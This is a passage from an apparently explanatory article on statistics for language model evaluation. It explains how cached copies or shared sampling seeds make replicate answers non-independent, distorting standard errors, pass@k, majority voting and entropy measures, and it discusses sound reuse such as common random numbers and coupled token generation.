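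Copied replicates cause a different problem. Suppose a harness requests $k$ answers to each question, but the cache returns $k$ copies of one answer. Each copy is as likely to be right as a fresh answer would be, so the average score is still unbiased, but its stated precision is too high.

With $k$ independent answers to each of $n$ questions, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{k}\right).$$

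Replicates reduce the within-question part but not the between-question part. Copies reduce neither, so the variance remains $(\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2)/n$, the same as for a single answer. An analyst who treats the $nk$ rows as independent will calculate a variance of $(\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2)/(nk)$, which is too small by a factor of $k$, so the standard error is too small by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$.

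For the constructed benchmark of 200 questions with evenly spread difficulty, five replicates give these standard errors:

| Replicates | Actual standard error | Standard error from treating 1,000 rows as independent |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent answers | 2.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Five copies | 3.5 points | 1.6 points |

A 95% confidence interval calculated from the copied rows would include the true value only about 62% of the time. In a comparison between two equally good configurations, each with copied replicates, the same method would produce a significant difference about 38% of the time instead of 5%.

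The table also shows that treating every row as independent is a mistake even when the answers are fresh. Miller warns against it because answers to the same question share that question's difficulty. Zhou and colleagues measure the effect with the *intraclass correlation*,

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2},$$

which is the share of the variance that comes from differences between questions. Treating all rows as independent makes the standard error too small by a factor of $\sqrt{1 + (k-1)\rho}$. On their programming problems, the median correlation was 0.744, which predicts intervals about 2.0 times too narrow with five runs, and they measured 2.05. Copies have a correlation of 1 whatever the benchmark, and the factor becomes $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.24. An analyst who was already pooling the rows would therefore have been badly wrong on this benchmark without any cache,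 and copying would have made matters only slightly worse.

### Pseudoreplication

Ecologists call this error *pseudoreplication*. Hurlbert (1984) introduced the term in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments* for testing an effect with measurements that are not independent replicates of it. In one example, a researcher sinks eight bags of maple leaves to a lake bed at 1 meter and eight at 10 meters to test whether the leaves rot faster at one depth than the other. If the eight bags at each depth all lie in one spot, a significant difference shows only that the two spots differ, and two spots at the same depth might have differed just as much. To compare the depths, the researcher has to spread the bags out at each depth.

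Hurlbert says the fault lies in the combination of design and analysis. Eight bags at one spot are a good way to measure that spot. Likewise, five copies of an answer do no harm if the analyst counts them as one answer.

Cached copies are an extreme case of pseudoreplication. Eight bags in one place will still rot at slightly different rates, but five copies of an answer contain exactly as much information as one. Lazic (2010) gives a closer comparison in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*: measuring one person's height ten times provides only one piece of information about the population's average height.

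Lazic also uses a simulated example to show how much the error can matter. A researcher takes ten measurements from each of two rats to test whether the rats come from a population with an average of 50, which they do. Treating the 20 measurements as independent gives a p-value of 0.00000027, which looks like very strong evidence against an average of 50. Averaging each rat's measurements first gives a p-value of 0.287, which is little evidence against it. The intraclass correlation in this example was 0.83, and Lazic notes that it reaches 1 when all the measurements from each rat are identical.

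The mistake has been common in other sciences. Hurlbert reviewed 176 ecological field experiments and found it in 48% of those that used statistical tests. Lazic found it in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36%. Those figures concern the analysis of real measurements, so they don't indicate how often caches copy answers in language model evaluations.

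What counts as an independent replicate depends on the claim. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a paper on language models in psychology, explains that repeated answers to the same prompt may be independent draws from one model, but they are not like answers from different people. Counting them as separate participants makes the intervals too narrow. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of harmful behavior in language models, treats each prompt, its paraphrases and all the answers to them as one unit, which reduced 195 labeled prompts to 75 independent units in one set of tests. A fresh answer can be a valid replicate for a claim about one model's behavior on one prompt, even if it isn't one for a claim about prompts in general, but a cached copy is not a valid replicate for either claim.

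### What a careful analysis still loses

Miller recommends averaging the replicates for each question first and then calculating the standard error from the $n$ averages. This gives the right standard error even if the replicates are copies, because each question's average is then a single answer's score, and the variation among the averages includes all of the luck in those answers. In the constructed example, the analyst would correctly report a standard error of 3.5 points rather than the 2.4 expected from five independent replicates.

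Averaging by question doesn't help an evaluator who cares only about the questions in the benchmark. The choice of questions then adds no uncertainty, and the variance of the score is $\sigma_w^2/(nk)$. Zhou and colleagues estimate $\sigma_w^2$ from how much runs on the same problem differ. Copies are identical, so the estimate is zero and the interval has no width. In the constructed example, the actual standard error would be 2.9 points. Wang describes a common shortcut, which is to run the whole benchmark several times and report the standard deviation of the scores. This fails too, because copied runs all have the same score.

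*ReasonBENCH* shows the variation between runs that copying would hide. It ran ten reasoning strategies 30 times each on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one document. The best strategy beat its nearest rival in 77% of head-to-head runs. If a cache had copied each strategy's first run 30 times, one of the two would have appeared to win every time, with up to a one-in-four chance that it was the weaker strategy.

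Copies also make an experiment less sensitive than its designer planned. Miller calculates the smallest difference that a comparison on 198 questions has an 80% chance of detecting. It is 13.2 points with one answer per question from each model, and 7.5 points with ten. If each model's ten answers to a question are copies of one answer, it stays at 13.2 points. A real difference of 7.5 points would then reach significance only about 35% of the time, so the evaluator could easily conclude that a real improvement didn't work.

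Two studies seem to disagree about how much precision repeated answers add. Zhou and colleagues found that even unlimited repetition would narrow a model's confidence interval by at most 23% on their benchmark, and by 14% for the median model. Wang found that averaging many answers improves precision substantially. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a typical paired comparison needs a difference of about 8 points to reach significance with one answer per problem, but only 2 to 4 points after averaging.

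Zhou and colleagues measure a single model's score, where variation in question difficulty dominates and repetition can't remove it. Wang measures the difference between two models on the same questions, so much of that variation cancels, and randomness in the answers makes up most of what remains. Temperature probably matters too. Zhou and colleagues used 0.3, while Wang found that randomness in the answers tends to dominate at temperatures between 0.7 and 1. Losing real replicates therefore probably matters most when comparing similar configurations at a fairly high temperature.

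### Scores that combine several answers

Copying answers doesn't change the expected average score, because each copy has the same expected score as a fresh answer. But some measures depend on how several answers to the same question combine. Copying changes the expected value of these measures, so adding questions doesn't remove the error.

The clearest case is pass@k. If each of the $k$ attempts succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is

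$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

At $p = 0.3$, pass@5 is $1 - 0.7^5 = 0.832$ if the five attempts are independent. If they are copies, they succeed or fail together, and the measured value falls to 0.3 on average, which makes the model look much less capable. Copying also makes the model look much more reliable, because the probability that all five attempts succeed rises from $0.3^5 = 0.002$ to 0.3.

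A cache may copy only some of the answers, for example when two of five requests reach the model before the first answer has been stored. The result then depends on the number of different draws. In a constructed example with $p = 0.3$:

| Independent draws among five answers | At least one succeeds | All five succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.510 | 0.090 |
| 3 | 0.657 | 0.027 |
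| 4 | 0.760 | 0.008 |
| 5 | 0.832 | 0.002 |

Using the standard estimator does not prevent this. Evaluators often generate $m$ answers, with $m$ larger than $k$, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate

$$1 - \binom{m-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{m}{k}.$$

This is the probability that a random selection of $k$ of the $m$ answers includes a correct one. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced the estimator, proves that it is right on average if $c$ follows a binomial distribution, as it does when the answers are independent. If all $m$ answers are copies of one answer, $c$ can only be 0 or $m$. The estimator then returns 0 or 1 for each question, and its average is $p$ for every $k$.

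The effect on a whole benchmark depends on how many problems the model solves only some of the time. Zhou and colleagues found that, on average across their 16 models, about 80% of problems were solved in all five runs or in none, so copying the first answer would not have changed the results for those problems. The remaining fifth can still matter. With their detailed prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash had an average score of 54.1% but solved only 36.4% of the problems in all five runs. The distribution they fitted to its results implies it would solve about 71% at least once in five attempts. Copying the first answer would have put both the 36.4% and the 71% at about 54%.

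Copying can also reverse a ranking. Wang imagines two models, one with a 10% chance of solving every question and another that always solves half of the questions and never solves the rest. With ten independent attempts per question, the first model would solve 65% at least once and the second 50%. With ten copies of a single attempt, the first would score 10% and the second would stay at 50%. For a task such as finding a proof, where a computer can check each attempt and only one has to work, the evaluator would choose the wrong model.

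*Majority voting*, in which a program asks a model the same question several times and submits the most common answer, has a similar weakness. On a true/false question that the model gets right 60% of the time, a vote among five independent answers is right 68% of the time, and Wang points out that this accuracy approaches 100% as the number of votes grows. A vote among copies of one answer is right only 60% of the time, so an evaluator comparing voting with a single answer would find no benefit. On a true/false question that the model gets right only 30% of the time, a vote among five independent answers lowers accuracy to 16%, but a vote among copies would hide that harm by keeping accuracy at 30%.

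Some programs use disagreement among a model's answers to estimate how uncertain it is. One measure, *semantic entropy*, groups answers that mean the same thing and calculates

$$H = -\sum_g q_g \log_2 q_g,$$

where $q_g$ is the proportion of answers in group $g$. Suppose five answers to the question about storing passwords recommend Argon2 twice, bcrypt twice and MD5 once. The entropy is 1.52 bits, which signals considerable uncertainty. If the cache returns five copies, there is only one group and the entropy is 0. The model appears completely certain, even if the copied answer is the unsafe MD5.

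That false certainty can change what a program does next. A configuration that asks a person for help when the entropy is above 1 bit would never ask. Dai and colleagues say that SpecFix can't use a simple prompt-only cache, partly because it relies on semantic entropy. If all 20 candidate programs were copies, every problem description would look unambiguous by this measure, and SpecFix could leave faulty descriptions unrepaired.

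## When is it sound to reuse the same answers?

Shared answers distort a comparison when an evaluator attributes text to a configuration that did not generate it. But sharing other things between two systems, such as random draws, can make a comparison more precise, and researchers who run computer simulations have done this deliberately since the 1950s. Evaluators can also study some questions properly only by using the same answers twice.

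### The same luck for both systems

Suppose a shop owner wants to know whether a faster checkout would shorten the queue. If she simulates the current checkout on one random day and the faster one on another, the faster one might look worse because its day happened to be busier. It is better to simulate both with the same customers arriving at the same times. This method is called *common random numbers*. Glasserman and Yao (1992), in *Some Guidelines and Guarantees for Common Random Numbers*, describe it as introducing dependence to reduce variance. Shared random numbers should make the covariance between the two systems' results positive, so the difference between them varies less. Each system still behaves as it would alone, so the average difference stays the same.

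Using the same random inputs for two systems works best when both respond to them in the same direction, as when a burst of customers lengthens the queue at either checkout. But *On the Effectiveness of Common Random Numbers* reports experiments with an inventory model in which shared inputs made the results negatively correlated, so the comparison was noisier than with independent runs.

Two simulations that start from the same seed often still use different random numbers for the same event. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, give the example of a disease simulation that takes all its random numbers from one sequence. One version includes a vaccine, and uses an extra random number for each vaccinated person to decide whether the vaccine protects them. If the vaccine is a placebo, the two versions should give identical results. But each extra draw shifts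 all the later ones, so a number that sets one person's recovery time in the version without the vaccine may decide another person's infection in the version with it. To prevent this, they calculate each random number from the seed and an identifier for the event, such as a particular contact between two people on a particular day. Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, aligned the draws with a related method. In some applications, they needed less than a tenth as many simulations to reach the same standard error.

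### Two models with the same noise

*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* applies this idea to language models. The researchers use a sampler that adds a random number $U_i$ to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total:

$$\text{next token} = \arg\max_i \,(\log p_i + U_i).$$

If the $U_i$ are independent draws from the Gumbel distribution, the sampler picks each token with exactly its probability $p_i$. *Coupling* two models means using the same $U_i$ for both at each position in the answer. In practice, the evaluator runs both models with this sampler and the same sampling seed, while each model still uses its own probabilities.

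Take a constructed true/false question that the first model gets right 60% of the time and the second 70% of the time. The outcome depends only on how far the wrong answer's random number exceeds the right answer's:

| Wrong answer's number minus right answer's | First model | Second model | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.41 | Right | Right | 60% |
| 0.41 to 0.85 | Wrong | Right | 10% |
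| Above 0.85 | Wrong | Wrong | 30% |

The average difference is correctly 10 points, and its variance is 0.09. If the models answered independently, the average difference would be the same but the variance would be 0.45, so an evaluator would need five times as many answers for the same precision. A faulty cache that returned the first model's answers for the second model would cut the variance to zero but also erase the 10-point difference.

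The method requires the models to share a vocabulary of tokens, so that each random number refers to the same token in both. It also requires access to the models' token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. The theory assumes that the sampler has *counterfactual stability*, which means that if certain random numbers make one model pick token A, the same numbers can make another model pick token B only if B's probability relative to A's is higher in the second model. The Gumbel sampler has this property. The researchers expect other samplers to give a smaller benefit.

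They prove that coupling reduces the variance of the difference by twice the covariance that the shared noise creates between the two models' scores on a question. In the example, the covariance is 0.18, so the variance falls by 0.36. They also prove that the covariance is positive when answers are one token long and either there are only two possible answers or the models' probabilities are sufficiently similar. The proofs don't cover longer answers, in which the models may soon be continuing different texts.

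The researchers therefore also measured how much coupling reduces the number of samples needed. They compared Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions in college computer science. Coupling needed 40% fewer samples to estimate the difference in accuracy to within about 3.4 points. The reduction reached 75% for very similar models, but was essentially zero for some dissimilar ones. Among pairs of Qwen models, coupling saved at least 10% of the samples for about 61% of pairs on a set of school mathematics problems, but for only about 32% on HumanEval's programming problems. The method therefore seems most useful for comparing closely related models, such as a model and a compressed version of it. *Cord* (2026), which uses shared sampling noise in a different kind of language model, points out that the method has no effect when each model always picks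 its most probable token.

Coupling can also change a ranking. This doesn't happen with average benchmark scores, which have the same expected difference either way. It can happen when a judge compares two models' answers and the evaluator ranks the models by how often they win. The researchers construct an example with three models and two equally common prompts:

| Model | Right on prompt 1 | Right on prompt 2 | Win rate, independent | Win rate, coupled |
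|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 100% | 15.5% | 5.3% |
| 2 | 48% | 90% | 15.7% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 50% | 89% | 16.2% | 3.0% |

Model 1 ranks last with independent answers and first with coupled ones, and more data would not change this. The coupled ranking matches the models' average accuracy, which is 70% for model 1, 69.5% for model 3 and 69% for model 2. The rankings differ because the win rate gives no credit for ties, and coupling turns many wins and losses into ties. In this example, both methods would give the coupled ranking if a tie counted as half a win.

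A similar change occurred with real models. The researchers compared six Llama models on 500 user questions, with GPT-4o as the judge. With independent answers, an 8-billion-parameter model and its 8-bit compressed version tied for first place, with win rates of 38.6% and 38.3%. With coupled answers, the uncompressed model was the clear winner, with 36.7% to the compressed version's 35.6%.

### Scores that cancel

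Sharing can also reduce the cost of scoring, which matters when the judge is a person or a paid model. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring What Matters*, distinguish two kinds of saving. Suppose a model and three updated versions of it all write the same response to a prompt. Scoring each response separately takes four calls to the judge. A cache of scores reduces this to one, because the text is the same each time. If the evaluator wants to know only how much each update improved on the original, even that call is unnecessary, because identical responses share a score and the difference is zero.

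Their method, CAFA, identifies which scores cancel before running the judge. In tests on updated versions of two small models, it removed 55.8% and 90.1% of the scoring calls that remained after caching, and the measured gains were the same as with full scoring. Total costs fell by less, between 7.5% and 23.2% depending on the model and the judge, because generating the responses also costs money.

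How many calls CAFA saves depends on what the evaluator reports. If the report also includes the original model's average score, nothing cancels and CAFA saves no calls. Estimating uncertainty can also require extra scores. Suppose the original model writes response A and the update writes B, and on a second draw the original writes B and the update writes A. The two score differences cancel in the average, but estimating their spread requires scoring both A and B.

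Independent responses are rarely identical, so CAFA saves almost nothing with them. Zhang and colleagues get more matches by sometimes copying the original model's response to the updated model. If the original model writes response $y$ with probability $p_0(y)$ and the update would write it with probability $p_1(y)$, their sampler copies it with probability

$$\min\left(1, \frac{p_1(y)}{p_0(y)}\right).$$

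When the sampler doesn't copy the original model's answer, it draws from the responses that are more likely under the updated model than under the original. For the 60% and 70% models above, it always copies a right answer. It copies a wrong answer with probability 0.3/0.4, or 75%, and otherwise replaces it with the right one. The second model's success rate is then 60% plus a quarter of 40%, which is the correct 70%, even though the two models share 90% of their answers. A cache with an incomplete key copies every answer, so the second model's measured success rate would be 60%.

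### Rescoring, pooling and stored verdicts

Most evaluators reuse answers in simpler ways, such as rescoring, in which two scorers mark the same stored answers. On the constructed 200-question benchmark, two identical scorers applied to separate runs would typically differ by about 4 points because the model's answers vary randomly between runs. Applied to the same stored answers, they would correctly show no difference. This result holds only for answers like the stored ones. Two scorers that give the same marks to one model's short answers may give different marks to another model's long ones.

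Evaluators can also estimate pass@k for several values of $k$ from one pool of answers. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* reports generating 200 answers per problem and using them for every $k$ up to 100. For example, suppose a pool contains 10 answers to a problem, and 3 are correct. Of the 45 possible pairs, 24 include at least one correct answer, so the estimate of pass@2 is 53.3%. Of the 252 possible groups of five, 231 include at least one correct answer, so the estimate of pass@5 is 91.7%.

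Each answer belongs to many of these groups, so the 252 groups are not independent trials. The estimates for different $k$ also come from the same pool, so a pool that happens to contain unusually good answers raises all of them. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026), a study of how language models explore different answers, concludes that a pool two to four times as large as $k$ gives a sufficiently stable estimate.

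Putting the pool's success rate into the formula $1-(1-p)^k$ underestimates pass@k on average. In the example, it gives 83.2% for pass@5. The error is most obvious with a pool of one answer, where the result is the same as for copied attempts.

A pool also has only one temperature, and the best temperature depends on $k$. For one model in the 2021 study, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because varied answers help only when the model has many attempts. A pool generated at 0.8 correctly estimates pass@1 at that temperature, but the model could do better on a single attempt at 0.2.

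Some evaluators store a judge model's verdicts so that reruns agree. Saberidokht describes such a system at Airbnb in *From weeks to a day*. The same judge's scores drifted by about 1% between runs on the same data, while the real differences between candidate models were often only 1% to 3%. Airbnb therefore cached verdicts under a key containing the sample, the model's output, the judge's configuration and the metric. Two candidates share a verdict only if they wrote the same text, and more than half of the outputs were identical across candidates. Without the cache, the judge might have scored identical outputs differently, adding noise to the comparison.

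When outputs differ, storing a verdict fixes one draw of the judge's noise but does not remove it. Saberidokht illustrates an unstable case with five scores for one example: 0.45, 0.83, 0.52, 0.88 and 0.60, which average 0.66. If the cache stored the first score, every later run would read 0.45, and this agreement would not show that the judge was reliable. Saberidokht prefers caching to repeated judging partly because a majority vote converges on the judge's typical opinion, which may be wrong. But a single stored verdict has the same bias, plus the random error of one draw. Zhang and colleagues, who also store a judge's first score, state that their error estimates exclude the variation between repeated calls.

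### One baseline for many treatments

An evaluator who tests several new prompts often compares them all with one stored set of baseline answers. This saves money, and each prompt's measured difference from the baseline is still right on average if the baseline's settings are correct. But all the comparisons share any chance error in the baseline's score. If that score happened to come out high, it lowers every prompt's measured difference by the same amount.

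Let $B$ be the baseline's score and $T_1$ and $T_2$ the scores of two new prompts on the same fixed questions. If each configuration has the same number of answers and its luck has the same variance $v$, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(T_1 - B) = \operatorname{Var}(T_2 - B) = 2v, \qquad \operatorname{Cov}(T_1 - B,\; T_2 - B) = \operatorname{Var}(B) = v.$$

The correlation between the two measured gains is therefore $v/2v$, or 0.5. On the constructed benchmark, each score has a standard error of 2.9 points from luck alone. About one baseline run in six will score at least that far below the baseline's true average. If five prompts that make no difference are compared with such a run, the expected measured gain for each is about 3 points or more.

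With the usual 5% test, a useless prompt has a 2.5% chance of appearing significantly better than the baseline, whether or not it shares that baseline with other prompts. The chance that at least one of five useless prompts appears better falls slightly, from about 12% with separate baselines to about 9% with a shared one. But a shared baseline makes false results cluster. If one useless prompt appears significantly better, the chance that a second one does too is about 18%, compared with 2.5% with separate baselines. An evaluator who sees several prompts beat the baseline may take this as repeated confirmation when the only cause is one baseline run that scored low by chance.

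This error shrinks as the baseline gets more answers, unlike the error from an outdated baseline. The correlation falls from 0.5 to 0.2 when the baseline has four times as many answers as each new prompt. Statisticians also have methods for this design. *Using Common Random Numbers and Control Variates in Multiple-Comparison Procedures* names Dunnett's procedure as a standard way to compare several alternatives with one control, and proposes a version that uses common random numbers. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six models on 1,497 questions. Claims that one model ranked above another held up only when the analysis both paired the questions and accounted for the number of comparisons.

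### Conditions for sound reuse

Reuse is sound if the evaluator intends it, the shared answer is valid for both configurations, the analysis is paired, and the report discloses the reuse. Intention matters because an evaluator who doesn't know that answers are shared can't check the other conditions.

Two configurations can validly share an answer if each could have produced it and the method of sharing preserves each one's probabilities. For example, two agent programs that begin by sending the same request to the same model can share its first reply, because both would draw that reply from the same distribution. They can't share the second reply if their second requests differ. If the evaluator wants five replicates, each needs its own first reply. Sharing answers validly is easy when comparing scorers, because both scorers mark the work of one configuration.

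The analysis must use the difference in scores on each question, because a method that assumes the answers are independent will get the uncertainty wrong. In the true/false example, such a method would use a variance of 0.45 instead of 0.09, making the confidence interval more than twice as wide as necessary. If sharing had made the scores negatively correlated, as in the inventory model, the interval would be too narrow.

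The report should state what the configurations shared, whether random draws, answers, the judge's verdicts or the baseline. Otherwise, readers may count several gains over one baseline as independent evidence, or mistake two runs that used the same stored verdicts for a successful replication.

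## Can answers be duplicated when the harness has no cache?

Turning off a harness's response cache doesn't guarantee independent answers. Five requests can each run the model and still return the same text if they all use the same random numbers. The model server may also have its own response cache. Prefix caching, by contrast, can slightly change the model's arithmetic, so that the same request gets a different answer.

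### One seed for every request

Researchers sometimes give two models the same random draws to compare them more precisely, but five replicates from one model can also get the same draws by accident. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) trace how this happens in vLLM.

To pick a token, vLLM first draws a random number $q_v$ for every token $v$ in the model's vocabulary, from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. It then divides each token's probability $p_v$ by its draw and picks the token with the largest ratio:

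$$\text{next token} = \arg\max_v \frac{p_v}{q_v}.$$

A token is more likely to win when its draw is small. Over many sets of draws, each token wins with exactly its own probability. This is because $q_v/p_v$ follows an exponential distribution with rate $p_v$, and a token's chance of having the smallest of several independent exponential numbers is proportional to its rate. The method is equivalent to the Gumbel sampler used for coupling, since $-\log q_v$ follows the Gumbel distribution.

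Suppose the password question has three possible answers, each one token long:

| Token | Probability | Draw | Probability divided by draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argon2 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.42 |
| bcrypt | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.75 |
| MD5 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.22 |

Here bcrypt wins because of its small draw, although Argon2 is more probable. With another set of draws, Argon2 or MD5 might win.

Evaluators often send vLLM a whole batch of prompts with one set of sampling settings. If those settings include a seed, vLLM creates a separate random number generator for each request, but starts every generator from that same seed. All the requests then get the same draws at their first token, the same draws at their second, and so on:

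```
one group of settings, seed = 42

Request 1   password question   draws 1.2, 0.4, 0.9   writes "bcrypt"
Request 2   password question   draws 1.2, 0.4, 0.9   writes "bcrypt"
Request 3   password question   draws 1.2, 0.4, 0.9   writes "bcrypt"
```

The separate generators are meant to keep a request's answer from depending on the other requests in its batch. Without a seed, vLLM draws the random numbers for the whole batch at once, and each request gets its own. An evaluator who sets a seed to make a run reproducible can therefore get copies instead of independent replicates.

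### The test with 64 identical prompts

Whether answers are duplicated depends on how the harness requests replicates. It can send the same question several times, or send it once and request several answers. In the second case, vLLM gives each answer a different seed, so the answers can differ.

Liu and Han combined the two methods in one test. They sent a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, 64 prompts under one seed and asked for 64 answers to each, for 4,096 answers in all. They then counted how many answers were distinct under two versions of vLLM:

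| Prompts | Seed | Distinct answers, vLLM 0.5.4 | Distinct answers, vLLM 0.10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 copies of a single special token | One for all | 64 | 166 |
| 64 copies of "The" | One for all | 64 | 68 |
| 64 different prompts | One for all | 4,080 | 4,085 |
| 64 different prompts | None | 4,085 | 4,084 |

Under version 0.5.4, the 64 answers within each request differed from one another, but every request returned the same 64 answers in the same order. The newer version had the same problem. Its extra distinct answers were mostly near-copies. They began identically and diverged late because of small numerical differences in how the server processed the batch.

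The test did not include identical prompts without a seed, so it doesn't show how often this model would repeat answers without one. But it is very unlikely that 64 requests would return the same 64 answers in the same order by chance.

A harness that sent five copies of a question under one seed would therefore have one independent draw instead of five. This would cause the same errors as cached copies, including wrong pass@k values and confidence intervals that are too narrow. Changing the cache settings would not fix these errors, because the model runs all five times.

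According to Liu and Han, the standard generation function in Hugging Face's Transformers library keeps the requests in a batch independent. SGLang, another program for serving models, has an optional mode for reproducible output that gives all the answers within one request the same seed. A proposed fix was still open in September 2026. Asking for five answers in one request therefore avoids the problem in vLLM but can cause it in SGLang's reproducible mode.

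Repeating a whole run with the same seed causes a similar problem. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) ran each question repeatedly under one fixed seed to get stable results, then repeated the evaluation under 16 different seeds. Changing the seed moved the scores much more than the study's baseline fluctuation. An evaluator who saw only the runs with one seed would have thought the scores far more precise than they were.

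Runs with the same seed don't always produce identical text, which makes the problem harder to notice. When Liu and Han reran the same prompts with the same seed in vLLM, only 13% of one model's answers and 7% of another's matched exactly. Two tokens sometimes had nearly equal ratios, and a tiny numerical difference changed which one was selected. The runs still used the same random draws, so differences in wording don't show that two runs are independent.

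### Different questions, the same luck

A shared seed rarely produces full copies when the prompts differ, because each prompt gives the tokens different probabilities. But a token with a very small draw can still win in many unrelated answers. If the token has probability $p$ and its draw is $x$, the chance that it wins, averaged over the other tokens' draws, is

$$w_x(p) = e^{-x(1-p)/p}.$$

If a token has a 5% probability and its random draw is at the 5th percentile, where smaller draws favor a token, its chance of being chosen rises to about 38%. With a shared seed, this happens at the same position in every answer where the token has a similar probability. In the test with 64 different prompts under vLLM 0.5.4, 25% of answers began with the same three words as another answer, compared with 9% without a seed.

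On a benchmark, this makes questions succeed or fail together. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) tested for this effect with small models that answered each benchmark 30 to 100 times. In twelve runs where every answer had its own seed, there was no sign that groups of questions were right or wrong together. In another run, all the questions in each pass over the benchmark shared a seed, and clear groups appeared. The groups largely followed the letter of the correct answer. A random draw that favored "B" did so in every question where the model wrote its answer letter at that position in its output, so questions with the correct answer B tended to succeed together. Only one run used a shared seed, but the same effect follows from the formula for picking tokens.

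The total score can hide this. In a constructed benchmark of 100 multiple-choice questions, a model guesses among four letters with equal probability. With independent draws, its score averages 25, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points. When the questions share a seed and every answer letter is at the same position, the model picks one letter for the whole benchmark. If each letter is correct for 25 questions, the score is exactly 25 every time, so it looks stable. If B is correct for 40 questions and each other letter for 20, the score is 40 a quarter of the time and 20 otherwise. The average is still 25, but the standard deviation doubles to 8.7 points.

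Real models know many of the answers, so the effect on a real benchmark would be smaller. But the standard error formulas assume that luck on one question is independent of luck on the next, and a shared seed breaks that assumption even with only one answer per question. As Ali points out, each question's distribution of answers stays correct. An evaluator who checks one question at a time, with a new seed for each pass, will therefore not detect the problem.

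A shared seed can also interfere with the comparison an experiment is meant to make. *Shared Autoregressive Context Can Distort Relationships in Synthetic Data* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model invented survey respondents, either one or many per request. The typical correlation between the answers being studied was 0.63 with fifty respondents per request but only 0.06 with one. Writing many respondents in one text might have created the stronger correlation, but every request also restarted from the same seed, and the run with one respondent per request restarted about fifty times as often. The paper acknowledges that this comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the shared text from that of the shared seed.

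### What happens when a model trains on its own answers

Researchers had found that models trained repeatedly on their own output soon begin to repeat phrases. Liu and Han mainly wanted to know whether random draws contributed to this. In each round, a model continued 4,200 prompts, a filter kept 2,100 of the texts, and Liu and Han trained a fresh copy of the original model on them. The newly trained model then wrote the texts for the next round.

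They measured diversity as the fraction of four-word sequences that were distinct, and compared four ways of setting seeds. These are the results for StableLM-2-1.6B, a model with 1.6 billion parameters:

| Seeds | Same for all requests in a round? | Same in every round? | Diversity before training | Diversity after three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed seed | Yes | Yes | 0.981 | 0.152 |
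| New shared seed each round | Yes | No | 0.981 | 0.955 |
| Fixed seed for each request | No | Yes | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| New seed for each request and round | No | No | 0.999 | 0.999 |

Diversity collapsed only when all requests shared a seed and that seed stayed the same in every round. Training made the tokens selected in the first round more probable, so the same random draws then selected them in even more texts. The meaningless phrase "Directory Wedding Simple Instructions" appeared in 2 of the 800 texts measured before training, 16 after one round, 577 after two and all 800 after three. At temperature 0.7, the collapse didn't occur in either of the two models tested for six rounds.

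A published dataset appears to contain copies made in this way. For a 2025 study of training on synthetic data, Kazdan and colleagues used a script that sent vLLM 64 identical empty prompts under one seed and asked for 64 answers to each. Liu and Han counted the released answers from Gemma-2-27B and found that one dataset from the second round of training had 12,531 rows but only 907 distinct answers. Three quarters of the rows were copies of 167 answers, each appearing 54 to 60 times, close to the 64 copies that one batch would produce.

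The count can't show how many of these answers the model would have repeated regardless of the seed. Some of the repetition also has a different pattern. For example, 222 answers each appear exactly four times. Liu and Han did not test whether the copies changed the study's conclusions.

The sharing of random draws within a batch carries over to ordinary evaluations, because it affects the first texts, before any training. In five models, 6% to 9% of those texts began with the same three words as another text when all requests shared a seed, and at most 0.3% did when each request had its own seed. The collapse doesn't carry over, because an evaluation doesn't train the model on its answers.

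The third row of the table shows that a run can have fixed seeds without sharing them between requests. However, if an evaluator repeats the whole run with those seeds, each request gets the same draws as before, so the second run is not an independent replicate of the first.

### Servers that store whole answers

A server can also duplicate answers by design. *Attention Once Is All You Need* (Norgren, 2026) describes a system from the company LayerScale that hashes the prompt's tokens to a number below $2^{32}$ and uses that number as the sampling seed. Identical prompts therefore produce identical outputs at any temperature. The server also caches up to 1,024 recent responses.

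Norgren (2026) explains in *Stateful Inference for Low-Latency Multi-Agent Tool Calling* that this response cache is for programs that repeat a call, for example to retry it, check for updates, or send the same request to several agents. A consistent answer may well suit these programs, but an evaluator who asks the password question five times to get five replicates would receive the same answer each time.

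Emptying the server's cache wouldn't make the replicates differ. The model would run again, but with the same seed, so it would write the same answer apart from any small numerical differences. Raising the temperature wouldn't help either, because the replicates would still share a seed. A small change to the prompt, such as an extra space, would produce a new seed, but the evaluator would then be testing a slightly different prompt.

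This method gives different questions different seeds, so it doesn't make them succeed or fail together as one seed for a whole batch does. A run with one answer per question is still a fair sample of what the model can write. The method causes harm when the evaluator asks for replicates or repeats the run to see how much the score varies.

The design in *Attention Once Is All You Need* also has a shortcut that can give different questions the same answer. The system handles continuous streams of data, such as stock prices. After each update, and before receiving any question, it computes which token the model would be most likely to write next. If that token is on a list of short answers and has a large enough lead over the second choice, the server can return it as soon as a question arrives, without processing the question. For example, "Is the price near a recent high?" and "Is trading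 volume rising?" could both get the answer "yes" solely because of this shortcut.

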